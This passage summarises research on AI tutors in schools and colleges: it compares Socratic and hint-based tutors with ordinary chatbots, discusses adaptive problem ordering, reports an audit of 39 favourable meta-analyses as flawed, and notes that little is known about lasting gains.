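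Walker and colleagues found that students were more likely to learn when AI helped them understand new material than when it did their work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Socratic tutors were among the tools that produced gains on immediate tests. In other studies, AI tutors and hints did no better than ordinary materials. Students often enjoyed working with AI more, even when it didn't help them learn more.

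The review also gives reason to be cautious about two ideas behind Asher and colleagues' tutor. In experiments with American college students, making them attempt a task before they could use AI brought no significant benefit, and neither did automatically offering help when they seemed to be struggling.

Stanford's earlier edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), was more favorable to tools built for teaching. It relied partly on a study by Bastani and colleagues, in which a hint-based tutor avoided the harm that the open chatbot caused. Walker and colleagues add Cao and colleagues' experiment and a German one, in which 241 pupils learned about as much from an ordinary chatbot as from versions with added prompts about motivation or study strategies. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than whether a tool is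 built for education.

The order of the problems can also matter. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes an experiment in which close to 800 Taiwanese students learned programming with the same tutor, which withheld answers. Students whose next problem depended on their performance scored higher on the final exam than those who followed a fixed order, by 0.15 SD according to Walker and colleagues. They also practised for about twice as long, so the extra time may explain the difference here too.

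Large summaries of the research are a poor guide, though their results look much more positive. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 were favorable, and the audit found serious flaws in them that peer reviewers had missed. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) also calls these summaries deeply flawed. Pooling results does not correct flaws in the original studies, such as testing students while they still had the tool or giving one group more time.

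Very little is known about lasting effects. Walker and colleagues found that gains from AI were still present three to seven days later in some of the American experiments they reviewed, but they found no evidence yet on whether such gains last longer.
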